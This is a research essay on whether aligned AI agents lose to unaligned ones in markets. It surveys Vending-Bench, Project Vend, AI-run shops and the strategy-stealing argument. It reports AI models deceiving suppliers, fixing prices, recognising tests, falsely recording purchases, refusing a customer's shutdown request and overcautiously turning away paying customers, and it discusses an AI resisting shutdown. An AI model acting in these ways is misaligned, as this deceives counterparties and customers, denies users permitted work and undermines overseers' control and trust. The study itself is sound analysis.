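The models in MemeEconomy stayed the same, but companies also retrain models on whatever sells. El and Zou (2025) did this in *Moloch's Bargain* with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics on Amazon, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about news stories. Each time, 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o mini, read two versions and chose the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning versions. In the variant shown here, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of each version.

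| Task | Model | Wins against its untrained self | Misleading messages before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Misleading messages, as judged by GPT-4o, became more common in five of the six cases, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. Another raised the reported death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. Populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour also increased.

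El and Zou conclude that competitive success comes at the expense of alignment. Their most striking figure is a 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media, where Qwen's rate rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. In some cases, deception explains little of the success. Llama's misleading sales pitches rose by 0.32 percentage points, while its win rate rose by 5.9 points. Even if every additional misleading pitch turned a loss into a win, those pitches would account for only about a twentieth of the gain. For Qwen on social media, the equivalent share is at most two-fifths. Llama mostly became more persuasive in ways that GPT-4o didn't flag as misleading, so a company could probably filter out the false claims and keep most of the extra sales.

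El and Zou's simulated market leaves out most of the ways lying can hurt a seller. The simulated customers read a pitch but never received the product, so they couldn't return it or refuse to buy again. Real people also preferred the trained Llama's pitches, in 520 of 925 comparisons, but they too saw only the text. The market is a reasonable model of a single sale to a stranger but a poor model of a long contract.

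### A year running a vending machine

Business relationships can last longer in Vending-Bench, a test by Andon Labs, a company that has AI models run real and simulated businesses. In the current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a vending machine for a simulated year, starting from a balance of $500, and tries to earn the largest profit possible. It finds suppliers, orders stock by email and sets prices. Epoch AI's description of the benchmark, *Vending-Bench 2*, lists dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and refund demands among the difficulties. The score is the year-end bank balance, averaged over five or six runs. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000.

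The instructions in Vending-Bench tell the model to do whatever it takes to maximise its balance, so a model that lies to a supplier may still be aligned with its owner. The benchmark measures how agents treat outsiders when their owner cares only about money.

In September, GPT-6 Astra led the table with $15,515, about a quarter of the human estimate. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes how three newer models treated their suppliers. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) covers Opus 5.

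| Model | Average balance | Conduct toward suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | kept goods it hadn't paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | invented bids from other suppliers |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | hid duplicate shipments as a written policy |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | invented price histories and misrepresented agreed terms |

All four models deceived their suppliers, yet the highest earner made over 50% more than the lowest. We need to compare them with more honest models to learn how deception affects earnings.

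In May 2026, Andon Labs published what looked like a comparison of aligned and unaligned agents, *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench: Better Alignment, Worse Performance*. Claude Opus 4.8 avoided most of the misconduct of its predecessors, which had lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. It still fixed prices with rivals, but less often, and it earned much less than the earlier models.

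Most of the mistakes Andon Labs lists are unrelated to honesty. Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, and in one run it spent more than $9,000 on a "membership". It often left its machine mostly empty. It did much better on a lower reasoning setting, where it used about a fifth as many reasoning tokens. Andon Labs suspects that longer reasoning made the model condense its memory more often and so lose more information.

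Bargaining may be an exception. Opus 4.7 talked suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted, and lying could have helped. Researchers could measure the effect of deception directly by running one model twice, once with an instruction never to deceive anyone, and comparing the balances.

Agents have also won with honest tactics. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 with clean tactics in April, while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds. The description comes from Sam Altman, whose company makes GPT-5.5, but it cites Andon Labs' results. On this evidence, general business skill affects the outcome more than honesty does.

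A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also distort its score. A Chinese news item, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), relays Andon Labs' account of how Claude Fable 5.2, one of today's strongest models, finished only twelfth. The model recognised the benchmark and remembered details from the paper about it. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that customers' complaints were test questions. It also bargained weakly and placed only small orders, so it missed wholesale prices. Some of its caution was reasonable, since the benchmark's description includes a warning about dishonest suppliers. But a model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave differently in a real shop.

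### Rivals on the same street

In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run vending machines at the same location and can email and trade with one another. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games in September.

| Model | Balance alone | Balance in the Arena |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |

Competition cut their balances by 12% to 27%, which gives sellers a reason to agree on prices. These three didn't collude, but several earlier models did. In February, Futurism described how Claude Opus 4.6 coordinated prices, steered rivals to expensive suppliers and sold stock at a markup to competitors that badly needed it. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 was the only model to propose price-fixing in a game against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In the company's other business simulations, Fable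 5 formed cartels in nine of 12 runs, compared with four for Opus 4.8. Fable 5 also planned to make one competitor dependent on it for supplies so that it could control that competitor's prices.

Agents often broke their price-fixing agreements. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a July game set on a busy San Francisco street, where GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, GPT-5.6 Sol two and Kimi K3 one. Breaking a price-fixing deal is dishonest toward rivals but good for customers, so the number of broken promises is a poor measure of harm.

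Repeated dealings made some cartels more stable. After agreeing with its competitors, Opus 4.8 raised the price of its main drinks by about 34%, and it threatened a price war against a rival that undercut it. Rivals can retaliate like this every day, but customers can only buy elsewhere, which doesn't help when every machine charges the same. Repeated dealings therefore encourage agents to keep their word to those who can punish them, even when the agents use the resulting trust to exploit others.

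Agents also paid attention to the risk of getting caught. When Opus 4.8 turned down a chance to collude, it usually cited the possible consequences, whereas an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had talked about ethics and integrity.

### Agents that run out of energy

Designers give a vending agent its suppliers, customers and goal. In *AI Agent Economics*, Zhang and Shang (2026) tested whether agents would start trading without any such roles. They ran 24 simulated worlds for up to 25 days each, with six identical agents per world running on either GPT or DeepSeek models. Each agent started with 38 units of energy, used 3 units a day plus 0.08 for each call to its model, and dropped out when it reached zero. Each day offered three cybersecurity tasks, worth 14, 22 and 34 units. Agents could also send messages, vote for a leader and give one another energy.

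The main comparison used 12 of these worlds, in which agents made 86 transfers. Of these, 34 went to agents that couldn't have paid the next daily charge, and in 30 of those cases the recipient survived it. In a separate world without tasks, agents talked and voted but gave one another nothing. Zhang and Shang take this as evidence that exchange depends on productive work. That evidence is limited, however, because it comes from a single world, and two of the 12 worlds with tasks also had no transfers.

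Scarcity affected what the agents traded. In four worlds where running out of energy had no consequences, the agents made only one transfer, but they still competed for office and made 36 promises of access to tasks. In the matching worlds where running out had consequences, they made 41 transfers.

In half of the 12 main worlds, the elected leader assigned the tasks. The other half also had a leader, but the system assigned tasks at random. Leaders who assigned tasks gave themselves more of the work, and energy was distributed more unequally. They also left fewer days with no one assigned to work, and the longest period an agent went without a task was shorter. As in Mohseni's bargaining model, whoever controlled something scarce had leverage over the other agents.

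These societies couldn't support themselves. Across the 12 worlds, agents solved 62 of 900 tasks and earned 944 units, about a quarter of the roughly 3,800 units that daily charges and model calls cost. The OpenLife agents did worse with real money, but the average agent in these worlds still lasted only 11 days. Gifts came to 135 units, less than 4% of costs, so they delayed a few deaths without changing the overall result.

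In Zhang and Shang's experiment, language models help one another survive without being told to. The experiment doesn't compare aligned with unaligned agents, since all six agents start out the same and serve no humans. Mutual aid could also help unaligned agents, because a population that shares its reserves loses fewer members to a run of bad luck.

### What alignment tests select for

People can also choose which models to copy by how well they do on alignment tests. Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, gives each simulated model a set of beliefs. Every belief has a signal, which is how good it looks on the test, and a true value, which is how good its effects are. A deceptive belief has a positive signal but a negative true value. A model's chance of being a parent in the next generation is proportional to

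e^(βF)

where F is its test score and β is the strength of selection. At β = 1, a model that scores 0.1 higher than another leaves about 1.1 times as many copies on average. At β = 15, it leaves about 4.5 times as many.

In the simplest version, signal and true value follow bell curves with correlation ρ. The expected share of deceptive beliefs at the start is then

1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/2π

Before selection, the deceptive share of beliefs is 25% if the test is useless (ρ = 0), 10% at ρ = 0.8 and zero if the test is perfect (ρ = 1). With a useless test, selection raises that share from 25% to about 35%, because it removes beliefs that look bad and keeps those that look good, whatever their effects.

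Eicher then drew beliefs from beneficial, neutral and deceptive clusters. On average, the deceptive cluster scored as well on the test as the beneficial one. When 10% of beliefs came from the deceptive cluster, 32% of the beliefs in the final population were deceptive. The increase is smaller than it appears, since some beliefs from the neutral cluster also count as deceptive. When 30% came from the deceptive cluster, the average model did about as much harm as good.

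Stronger selection made little difference to the final deceptive share. When models could also mutate, stronger selection greatly increased their test scores, but their average true value fell slightly. A company that copies only its best-scoring models gains little if the test can't distinguish good beliefs from deceptive ones. Lo and Zhao give a similar reason for their advice to improve tests before raising penalties.

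Eicher found that gradually making the test a better guide to true value reduced the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points but also lowered test scores. Replacing test questions with ones that targeted common deceptive beliefs reduced true value when done alone. Combining both changes with mutation reduced the deceptive share by 8.7 points and raised true value without lowering test scores. Mutation supplied new beliefs, and the better tests could select the good ones.

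Better detection lowers test scores, which Eicher calls economically destructive. But the simulation has no economy, and a lower score on a more accurate test might cost a developer nothing. If customers bought models based on their test scores, the developer with the more accurate test would lose sales unless its competitors had to use the same test.

### Do earnings buy more copies?

A small advantage compounds only if agents can turn their earnings into more agents, and few of these simulations allow that. In MemeEconomy, karma keeps an agent in the game, and a vending agent's profit stays in its bank account. Zhang and Shang's agents can die but can't reproduce. El and Zou train the next version of a model on its winning messages, and Eicher's best-scoring models leave more copies, but the agents don't pay for the training or the copies with their earnings.

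Chassang's farming game comes closer, because agents that keep more beer can win more farms. Zhang and Shang also mention earlier work in which agents forage, share, reproduce and attack in a Sugarscape-style world. In the self-replicating server experiment, income paid for new servers, but the program had no chance to deceive anyone.

To see what reproduction would add to El and Zou's results, suppose that every sale paid for the same number of copies of the model that made it. The trained Llama won 55.9% of comparisons with its untrained self, so its numbers would double relative to the untrained model's about every three generations. It would gain much more slowly on a rival that was equally persuasive but left out the additional misleading pitches. Those pitches could add at most 0.32 percentage points to its win rate, so it would beat the honest rival by no more than about 50.3% to 49.7%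 and would need more than 50 generations to double its numbers relative to that rival's.

A modest penalty could reverse an advantage this small. An additional misleading pitch gains at most one sale. If it also has a one-in-ten chance of losing a customer who would have made more than ten further purchases, the deceptive seller earns less on average and is copied less often. If customers buy only once and there are no fines, nothing offsets the gain, so deception spreads, even if slowly.

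In practice, agents would need to make a profit before they could reproduce from their earnings. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI models compete for real money by running businesses they design. Eight of the businesses it listed in early December had made no more than four sales each, and all eight had lost money.

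## What do real markets show about constrained and unconstrained sellers?

No market yet has self-funding unaligned agents competing with aligned ones at scale. The closest evidence comes from markets that include one part of this competition. AI systems already run a few real shops, and the shops' accounts show whether honesty or generosity costs a seller money. Companies choose between more and less restricted AI models. Governments have interrupted sales of lawful AI products, and human firms have always had to compete with rivals that break the rules.

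### An honest shopkeeper that lost money

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a small shop that Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop consisted of a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and dealt by text message with customers, who were Anthropic employees. Staff from Andon Labs did the physical work. Claude was told to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

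Claude lost money, mostly by being too agreeable. The worst loss came from metal cubes that it sold for less than it had paid. Customers talked it into discount codes, and it gave away items ranging from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. When an employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense if 99% of customers were staff, Claude announced the end of discount codes, then brought them back within days. It also made mistakes unrelated to being agreeable, such as only promising to keep a request in mind when a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online.

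Anthropic suspects that training Claude to be a helpful assistant made it too willing to agree to requests. If so, this was an alignment tax, because training meant to make AI do what people want reduced its earnings. But Claude wasn't well aligned with the shop's owners, who had asked for a profit, and a more faithful agent would have earned more. Claude also refused to sell sensitive items or explain how to make harmful substances, which is closer to the handicap that Hendrycks describes. Those refusals probably lost it very little money, since employees made many such requests to see if it would misbehave.

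Anthropic's later report *Project Vend* (2025) covers a second phase with newer Claude models and machines in San Francisco, New York and London. Weeks with losses largely disappeared. One of the most effective changes was making the agent follow procedures, such as researching prices and delivery times before quoting a customer. Prices rose and waits got longer, but the quotes became realistic. The agent could also now see what it had paid for each item.

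None of these changes made the agent less honest or reduced human control over it. It still couldn't make payments itself, so a person checked every purchase. However, the agents needed a lot of human support, including help getting out of awkward situations with customers, and Anthropic doesn't report what that labour would have cost. The business may have been profitable only because its owner provided some of the oversight for free.

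Anthropic also tried a second AI agent as the shopkeeper's manager. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but the manager approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The manager ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and shared many of its weaknesses, which is the problem Catalini and colleagues expect when AI checks AI. Anthropic thinks the business may have made money despite the manager.

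The agents remained easy to exploit. *Wall Street Journal* reporters who tested both setups manipulated the agent into giving away its whole inventory, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). At Anthropic, the agents nearly agreed to a contract that fixed the price of onions months in advance, which a 1958 US law forbids. The shopkeeper also offered an employee a security job at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. An agent can break the law out of ignorance even if it is no less aligned than its competitors.

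Making agents harder to exploit could make them less honest. Novak (2026) reports in *AI Will Make a Perfect CEO One Day* that Andon Labs attributes Claude Opus 4.8's poor performance on Vending-Bench to Anthropic's removal of training in business skills and in resisting adversaries. Andon Labs thinks this training had also contributed to earlier models' dishonest dealings. If developers can't teach agents to resist exploitation without making them less honest, honest agents will lose revenue. Results from the real shops suggest that checklists and better records can replace at least some of that training.

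### Bigger businesses

Vending machines are now relatively easy for AI agents to run. Lukas Petersson, chief executive of Andon Labs, said in June 2026 that he didn't think humans could do much better than the agent at Anthropic (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). Petersson has an interest in saying so, since Andon Labs now offers its platform to other businesses. But even he describes the company's shop and café, which involve human staff and city regulators, as messier.

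Two real businesses run by AI agents have struggled to make money. Andon Market, a San Francisco shop run by an agent called Luna, opened in April 2026 with $100,000. By September it had $60,000 left, and its revenue was far less than the cost of running its AI model. In Stockholm, a café run by an agent called Mona had sold $5,700 worth of food and drink by May but had less than $5,000 left of a budget of over $21,000. PBS reports that much of the money went on one-time setup costs, so the owners hoped the finances would improve. But *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) found in November that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days. On many days, running the model cost at least as much as the café took in.

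In the growth accounting, running costs are 60% of revenue. On the café's bad days, its AI model alone costs at least 100% of revenue, before rent, wages and coffee. The café stays open because its owner covers the losses, but a self-funding agent with the same results would have to close. Andon Market also has outside support. Its backers will cover rent and operations for three years, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026).

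These agents aren't especially truthful, but their false statements rarely make money, and in two reported cases the agent had nothing to gain. Luna told NBC News that it had ordered tea from a particular supplier and explained why the tea suited the shop, which doesn't sell tea. Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store* quotes the correction Luna emailed minutes later. Another Andon Labs agent, buying supplies for a *Fortune* conference, recorded items as purchased when it hadn't bought them, then ordered everything the night before the event.

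The conference agent also refused when a *Fortune* employee, who was a customer, asked it to terminate itself and hand control to a human. This resembles resistance to shutdown, but an agent can accept correction from its owner without accepting it from everyone, and a seller that any customer could switch off would not last long. A more useful test would be whether the agent obeyed Andon Labs.

All of these sellers operate under some supervision. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) states that staff could still read almost every customer conversation, but not everything else the vending agents wrote. The company used other AI agents to watch for obvious misconduct. So the shops can show what supervised agents earn, but there is no unsupervised competitor to compare them with.

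### Do scruples cost sales?

Andon Labs' Make Me a Million-Bench, a contest that began on 30 November 2026, comes closer to a comparison. Three of the strongest models each started five online businesses. According to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), each business had $1,000, a bank account and a website. The rules required delivery within 24 hours and easy refunds, and banned unsolicited sales messages. All 15 businesses lost money.

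| Model | Total sales | Revenue per business | Spending per business | Loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $140 | $342 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $26 | $282 | $256 |

The spending figures are revenue plus loss, and leave out the cost of running the models.

Gemini 4 Neon, the least scrupulous model, did worst. It twice entered invented birth dates on sign-up forms and promised customers things it didn't yet have. Claude Fable 5.2 refused to give a false birth date, yet made 11 of the 12 sales. GPT-6.2 Astra, the most cautious model, wouldn't accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf, and it interpreted the delivery rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers. Every model lost money selling, and GPT-6.2 Astra finished first because it spent the least and so had the smallest loss.

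That caution would become a handicap if sales were profitable, because an agent that refused terms of service would give up revenue that its competitors could keep. Sales may be profitable soon. About 1.7% of the people who clicked on Fable's advertisements bought something, compared with a typical 4% for businesses run by people. At 4%, Fable's five businesses would have taken in about $1,640 and spent about $1,710, assuming the extra orders cost nothing to fulfil. That is close to breaking even before the cost of the model.

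The earlier trial by Bottleneck Labs had looser rules and worse results. Its seven agents sent 2,797 emails, attracted 11 genuine visitors and made no sales to anyone but themselves. But Bottleneck Labs stopped the agents that had billed strangers and voided the invoices once recipients complained, so we can't tell how many people would eventually have paid. Collecting 1% of the $12,431 billed would have brought in $124, more than any honest agent in that trial earned.

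The two trials also used different models and budgets, so we can't attribute the difference to the ban on unsolicited messages alone. Neither trial lasted long enough for reputation to matter. At most, they show that agents with few scruples don't currently have an easy source of income that honest agents lack.

### What do companies pay for?

Anthropic promotes itself as a developer that puts safety first, and it has done well with business customers. In December 2025, the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures estimated in *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* that Anthropic received 40% of business spending on language models, compared with 27% for OpenAI and 21% for Google. Menlo Ventures is an investor in Anthropic.

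Capability is a simpler explanation than demand for safety for much of Anthropic's lead. Menlo put Anthropic's share of spending on coding models at 54%, and programmers widely preferred its models at the time because they wrote better code. If buyers were paying mainly for safety, the lead should also be large in fields such as health care and law, where mistakes are expensive, and should survive when a less restricted competitor releases a better model. A clean test would compare how buyers choose between two equally capable models with the same price but different safety records. Nobody appears to have done this with real purchases.

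OpenAI evidently thinks alignment helps sell models, since *GPT-6 Astra* introduces its model as the most intelligent and aligned in the world. The company also warns customers that extra safety checks can slow, pause or stop legitimate work, and that a task interrupted in the API will stop altogether. So customers who want the model's capability have to accept some disruption from oversight.

OpenAI adds that it aims for a model that reliably stays within its authorised scope, so that these protections don't have to intervene. A well-aligned model would then be cheaper to use than a poorly aligned one with the same checks, because it would overstep less often, trigger fewer interruptions and need less investigation.

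Customers seem to worry about price more often than alignment. Fortune (2026) quotes an executive at an AI company who told analysts that every customer conversation was about token budgets, or what customers spend on running models. Reliability is part of that concern because some of the money goes on agents that call themselves repeatedly to correct earlier mistakes, so an agent that gets things right the first time is also cheaper. But customers who pay for reliability aren't paying to prevent hidden harm to strangers.

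Insurance could turn some of that harm into a cost for the buyer. If an unaligned agent cost 9.5% of revenue more to insure than an aligned one, the difference would cancel its lead in the worked example. This would require insurers to tell the two apart. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, instead introduced optional exclusions that let them leave generative AI out of general liability policies from January 2026. A blanket exclusion removes the same protection from careful and careless companies. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup launched in 2025, more usefully links cover to an audit of the agent, but a few such policies are unlikely to affect the whole market.

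### When a government removes a lawful product

Aligned systems can also lose access to the market. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes how this happened under a policy that officially involves no licensing. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

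The withdrawal lasted 19 days, or about 5% of a year. If a company's agents earned nothing for that long every year, average monthly revenue in the worked example would fall from 100 to about 95. Aligned growth would fall from 4.5% to about 3.5% a month, and the hazard needed to cancel the unaligned lead would rise from 1.9% to 2.9%. The real loss was probably smaller, because customers could switch to Anthropic's older models or to another company's overseen models. In the second case, Anthropic lost revenue but aligned agents as a group didn't.

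An order like this works because the company receiving it can be found and obeys the law. Anyone running an agent on downloaded weights could have ignored it. But a self-funding agent that rented one of the withdrawn models would have suddenly lost access to it, with no owner to arrange a replacement.

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, has been investigating AI companies since the summer of 2026. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) reports that the commission sought documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. According to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026), it then demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic said the inquiry could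 bring significant costs and change how it designs its models.

Inquiries like this could discourage openness. A company that looks for dangerous behaviour in its own models and publishes what it finds gives investigators something to ask about. Subpoenas can also obtain unpublished findings, but a company that never looks has little to hand over. Regulators could correct this by requiring every large developer to run the same tests and report the same kinds of incident, though this wouldn't cover foreign developers outside their jurisdiction or agents without owners.

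Visible, compliant sellers also get legal standing in return. In the earlier list of mild burdens, lacking legal standing cost an unaligned agent about 11 per unit of compute, while a 19-day withdrawal each year cost about 5. On those invented figures, a compliant seller could have its product withdrawn for 19 days twice a year and still be slightly better off than a seller without legal standing. Longer or more frequent withdrawals would reverse this.

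### Competition and ethics among people

*Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* (Shleifer, 2004) explains how competition can spread conduct that people usually blame on greed, such as child labour, bribery and the manipulation of company earnings. Suppose every factory earns $10 on a product that sells for $100, and hiring children would save $8 per unit. Once competitors hire children and cut their prices by $8, an owner who refuses earns only $2. Owners who dislike child labour may have been willing to give up some profit to avoid it when they earned $10, but at $2 fewer will be willing to do so or able to stay in business if they do.

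Shleifer is more hopeful about the long run. Competition makes societies richer, and richer people are willing to pay more for ethical conduct, both as owners and as customers. Growth may also change what people consider ethical.

The first half of this argument applies to AI. If an agent that cheats costs less per job, prices fall and owners of honest agents have less to spend on oversight. The second, hopeful half depends on people keeping the gains from growth, because richer customers can insist on aligned agents and richer voters can demand that governments enforce rules. If the gains go to agents that keep their earnings, people don't become more willing to pay for alignment. Chassang's farms and the economies in Ely and Szentes's model can expand while people consume little or nothing.

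Experiments give a rough idea of how much competition changes individuals' moral behaviour. For *Competition and Moral Behavior* (PNAS, 2023), Huber, Dreber and colleagues invited research teams to design experiments on the question, then randomly chose 45 of the 95 designs and assigned 18,123 participants to them. On average, competition made behaviour slightly less moral, by about 0.085 standard deviations. If half of people would cheat without competition, an effect that size would raise the share to about 54%.

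Results varied considerably between designs, more than chance would explain, so a single experiment could easily have been misleading. The same caution applies to single experiments with AI. In MemeEconomy, the survival condition raised harmful choices by almost 15 percentage points, over three times the human effect in this example. Language models may give way to pressure more easily than people do, or the threat of elimination may just be stronger pressure than most of the 45 designs applied.

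Huber and colleagues found that competition had a small effect on people's behaviour over a short time, but they didn't measure what happens when less ethical owners drive the others out of business, as they may in Shleifer's factories. This kind of selection is slow among people because a successful cheat can't make copies of themselves, and their employees may object, resign or report them. A company can copy a profitable agent thousands of times in a day, and every copy will have much the same scruples. The company can also correct all of those copies in one update, which no employer can do with its staff, so the speed helps whoever decides which version to copy.

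## Could humans with aligned AI copy whatever unaligned AI does?

If an unaligned agent finds a profitable way to grow, people with aligned agents could do the same thing and keep the proceeds. Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) generalizes this idea, claiming that whatever an unaligned AI could do to gain influence over the distant future, a group of humans with similar resources could do something equivalent and gain about as much. The influence has to be flexible, meaning that people can decide later how to use it, because unlike an AI that only wants paperclips, they don't yet know what they want in the long run.

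The name "strategy-stealing" comes from game theory. In noughts and crosses, both players can make the same moves and an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a guaranteed win, the first player could make any opening move and then follow the same winning plan, so the second player can't have one. Christiano expects aligned AI to find strategies through the same kind of planning that unaligned AI uses, not by spying on its rivals' moves.

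### Ninety-nine groups against one

Suppose humans control 99% of the world's resources and an unaligned AI controls 1%. Humans could divide their resources among 99 equal groups, each of which does what the AI would do in its place. Each group should then end up with about as much influence as the AI, so humans as a whole should keep 99%.

Christiano takes this argument from a theorem in Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*. In Taylor's model, each player's share of a fixed total depends on the players' actions and can also depend on unknown facts about the world. The game is symmetric, so two players who swap actions also swap shares. For any whole number k above 1, a coalition containing at least (k − 1)/k of the players can expect at least (k − 1)/k of the total. For example, when k = 100, a coalition of 99% of the players can expect at least 99% of the total.

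To prove this, Taylor splits the coalition into k − 1 groups, each as large as its opponent. Each group chooses its actions at random, with the same probabilities as the opponent but independently of the other groups. The opponent and the groups are then interchangeable in the game, so the opponent's expected share of the total is at most 1/k. The 99 human groups don't have to coordinate with one another.

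The guarantee is weaker for small majorities. A coalition with 60% of the players qualifies only for k = 2, so it is guaranteed only half of the total. A commenter on Taylor's post noted that in some games, even coalitions of nearly two-thirds can't get more than half.

A majority that does coordinate can sometimes take almost everything. In another of Taylor's examples, each player names a number, and those who name the most popular one share the whole total. If there are 1,000 numbers, a coalition with 51% of the players can pick one at random and name it together. Each of the other players has a one-in-1,000 chance of guessing it, so the minority can't guarantee itself anything and can expect at most 0.1% of the total.

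Taylor's theorem assumes that nobody can destroy resources and that the majority knows how its opponent chooses its actions. In reality, the best way to gain resources depends on circumstances such as location. A group would have to copy the way its opponent turns circumstances into plans, and Taylor doesn't explain how to do that.

*A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* compares humanity to a hedge fund with $1 million that accidentally gives $100,000 to a competitor. The fund splits the remaining $900,000 among nine smaller funds that use the competitor's methods, so it expects to keep 90% of the money. This fails if the competitor hides its methods, or if the methods require machine-learning engineers that the fund doesn't have. With the competitor's code and data, the fund could copy the methods without those engineers.

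Humans can copy an unaligned AI in this way only if their own AI is about as good at finding and carrying out plans. They must also have resources that are useful for many purposes, such as money and compute, and the unaligned AI's strategy must work equally well for someone with different goals.

### What Christiano thinks could go wrong

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail, and considers a failure of alignment the most important. If developers can build smart AIs but can't make them pursue human goals, only people who share the AIs' goals can benefit from building them. The assumption therefore can't be used to show that alignment is achievable or requires few resources. But it does set a lower target for alignment researchers, because their AI only has to be as good as an unaligned one at gaining influence.

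Several other failures come from human weaknesses. An AI that serves people has to keep them alive, which gives an enemy something to threaten. Christiano thinks people could go into cold storage until the danger passed, though most would hate this and it almost certainly won't be necessary. Unaligned AI also has physical weaknesses because it relies on complex infrastructure.

If an AI's goal is whatever a particular person wants, someone can also redirect the AI by manipulating that person. People could protect themselves by talking to almost nobody, but few would accept that. Some values may be easier to spread than others. People might adopt a slogan like "maximise the complexity of the universe" more readily than a subtle view of what makes life worth living, and those who hold the subtle view can't copy that advantage.

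People also want to consume some of their resources. If an unaligned AI with 1% of the world's resources invests everything and humans invest a tenth of theirs, the AI accounts for about 9% of total investment. Christiano treats this as a one-time advantage that a majority could partly reverse, for example by taxing savers.

Unaligned AIs may cooperate more easily than humans if their goals are simple enough to combine into one explicit plan. Humans who want flexible resources have to agree on who will control those resources later. A reckless AI could also take profitable risks that cautious people avoid. Christiano doubts this adds much danger, because causing extinction deliberately seems much easier than causing it by accident.

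Christiano is less worried about the remaining failures. Large institutions might pursue goals of their own, but for now they are weaker than people in the relevant sense. Future generations may want different things, but people today hold their values only because earlier generations gave way. If civilisations like ours exist inside computer simulations, the best strategies could be very strange, but he sees no particular reason humans couldn't copy them.

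A comment on the post, *Categorising the ways that the strategy-stealing assumption can fail*, adds that small groups can leave large ones to pay for things that benefit everyone. Paying reduces the large group's share of resources more when the two sides are evenly matched. Suppose preventing extinction costs 5% of the world's resources and humans pay for all of it. If they start with 99%, their share falls to 98.9%, but if they start with half, it falls to 47.4%.

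Christiano concludes that the assumption isn't strictly true but is close enough to use as a starting point. Some readers concluded from the same list of failures that the assumption is mostly false. The list is consistent with either view because Christiano gives few estimates of how large each failure is.

### Can an AI defer to people and still plan as well?

In the comments on Christiano's post, Wei Dai questioned whether an AI that defers to its user can keep up with one that doesn't. If the AI respects the user's current wishes, it also has to go along with the user's mistakes, which a rival can exploit. Dai gave the example of a person playing chess against a superhuman AI. The person may know that the opponent is gaining better positions but can't stop it without letting another AI, one that plays only to win, choose every move.

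Christiano replied that a user's wishes needn't be as specific as starting a car company. The user could ask the AI to make money and keep the user in control of it, and leave the rest to the AI. Dai pointed out that Christiano's earlier proposals described much narrower wishes, such as scheduling an appointment or fixing a bug. Dai suspected that Christiano was using narrow wishes to argue that the AI would be safe and broad ones to argue that it would be competitive. Christiano answered that the narrow versions were only for training, and that the finished AI would act on what its user would want after careful reflection.

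This answer makes the AI more competitive but could make it harder to correct. Dai noted that such an AI might decide, rightly or wrongly, that its user would on reflection want it to keep running, and then resist shutdown. It would then no longer be an aligned agent in the sense used here. Christiano agreed that, to be safe, people may want to make the AI accept correction in all cases, and they would then have to accept any resulting loss of competitiveness.

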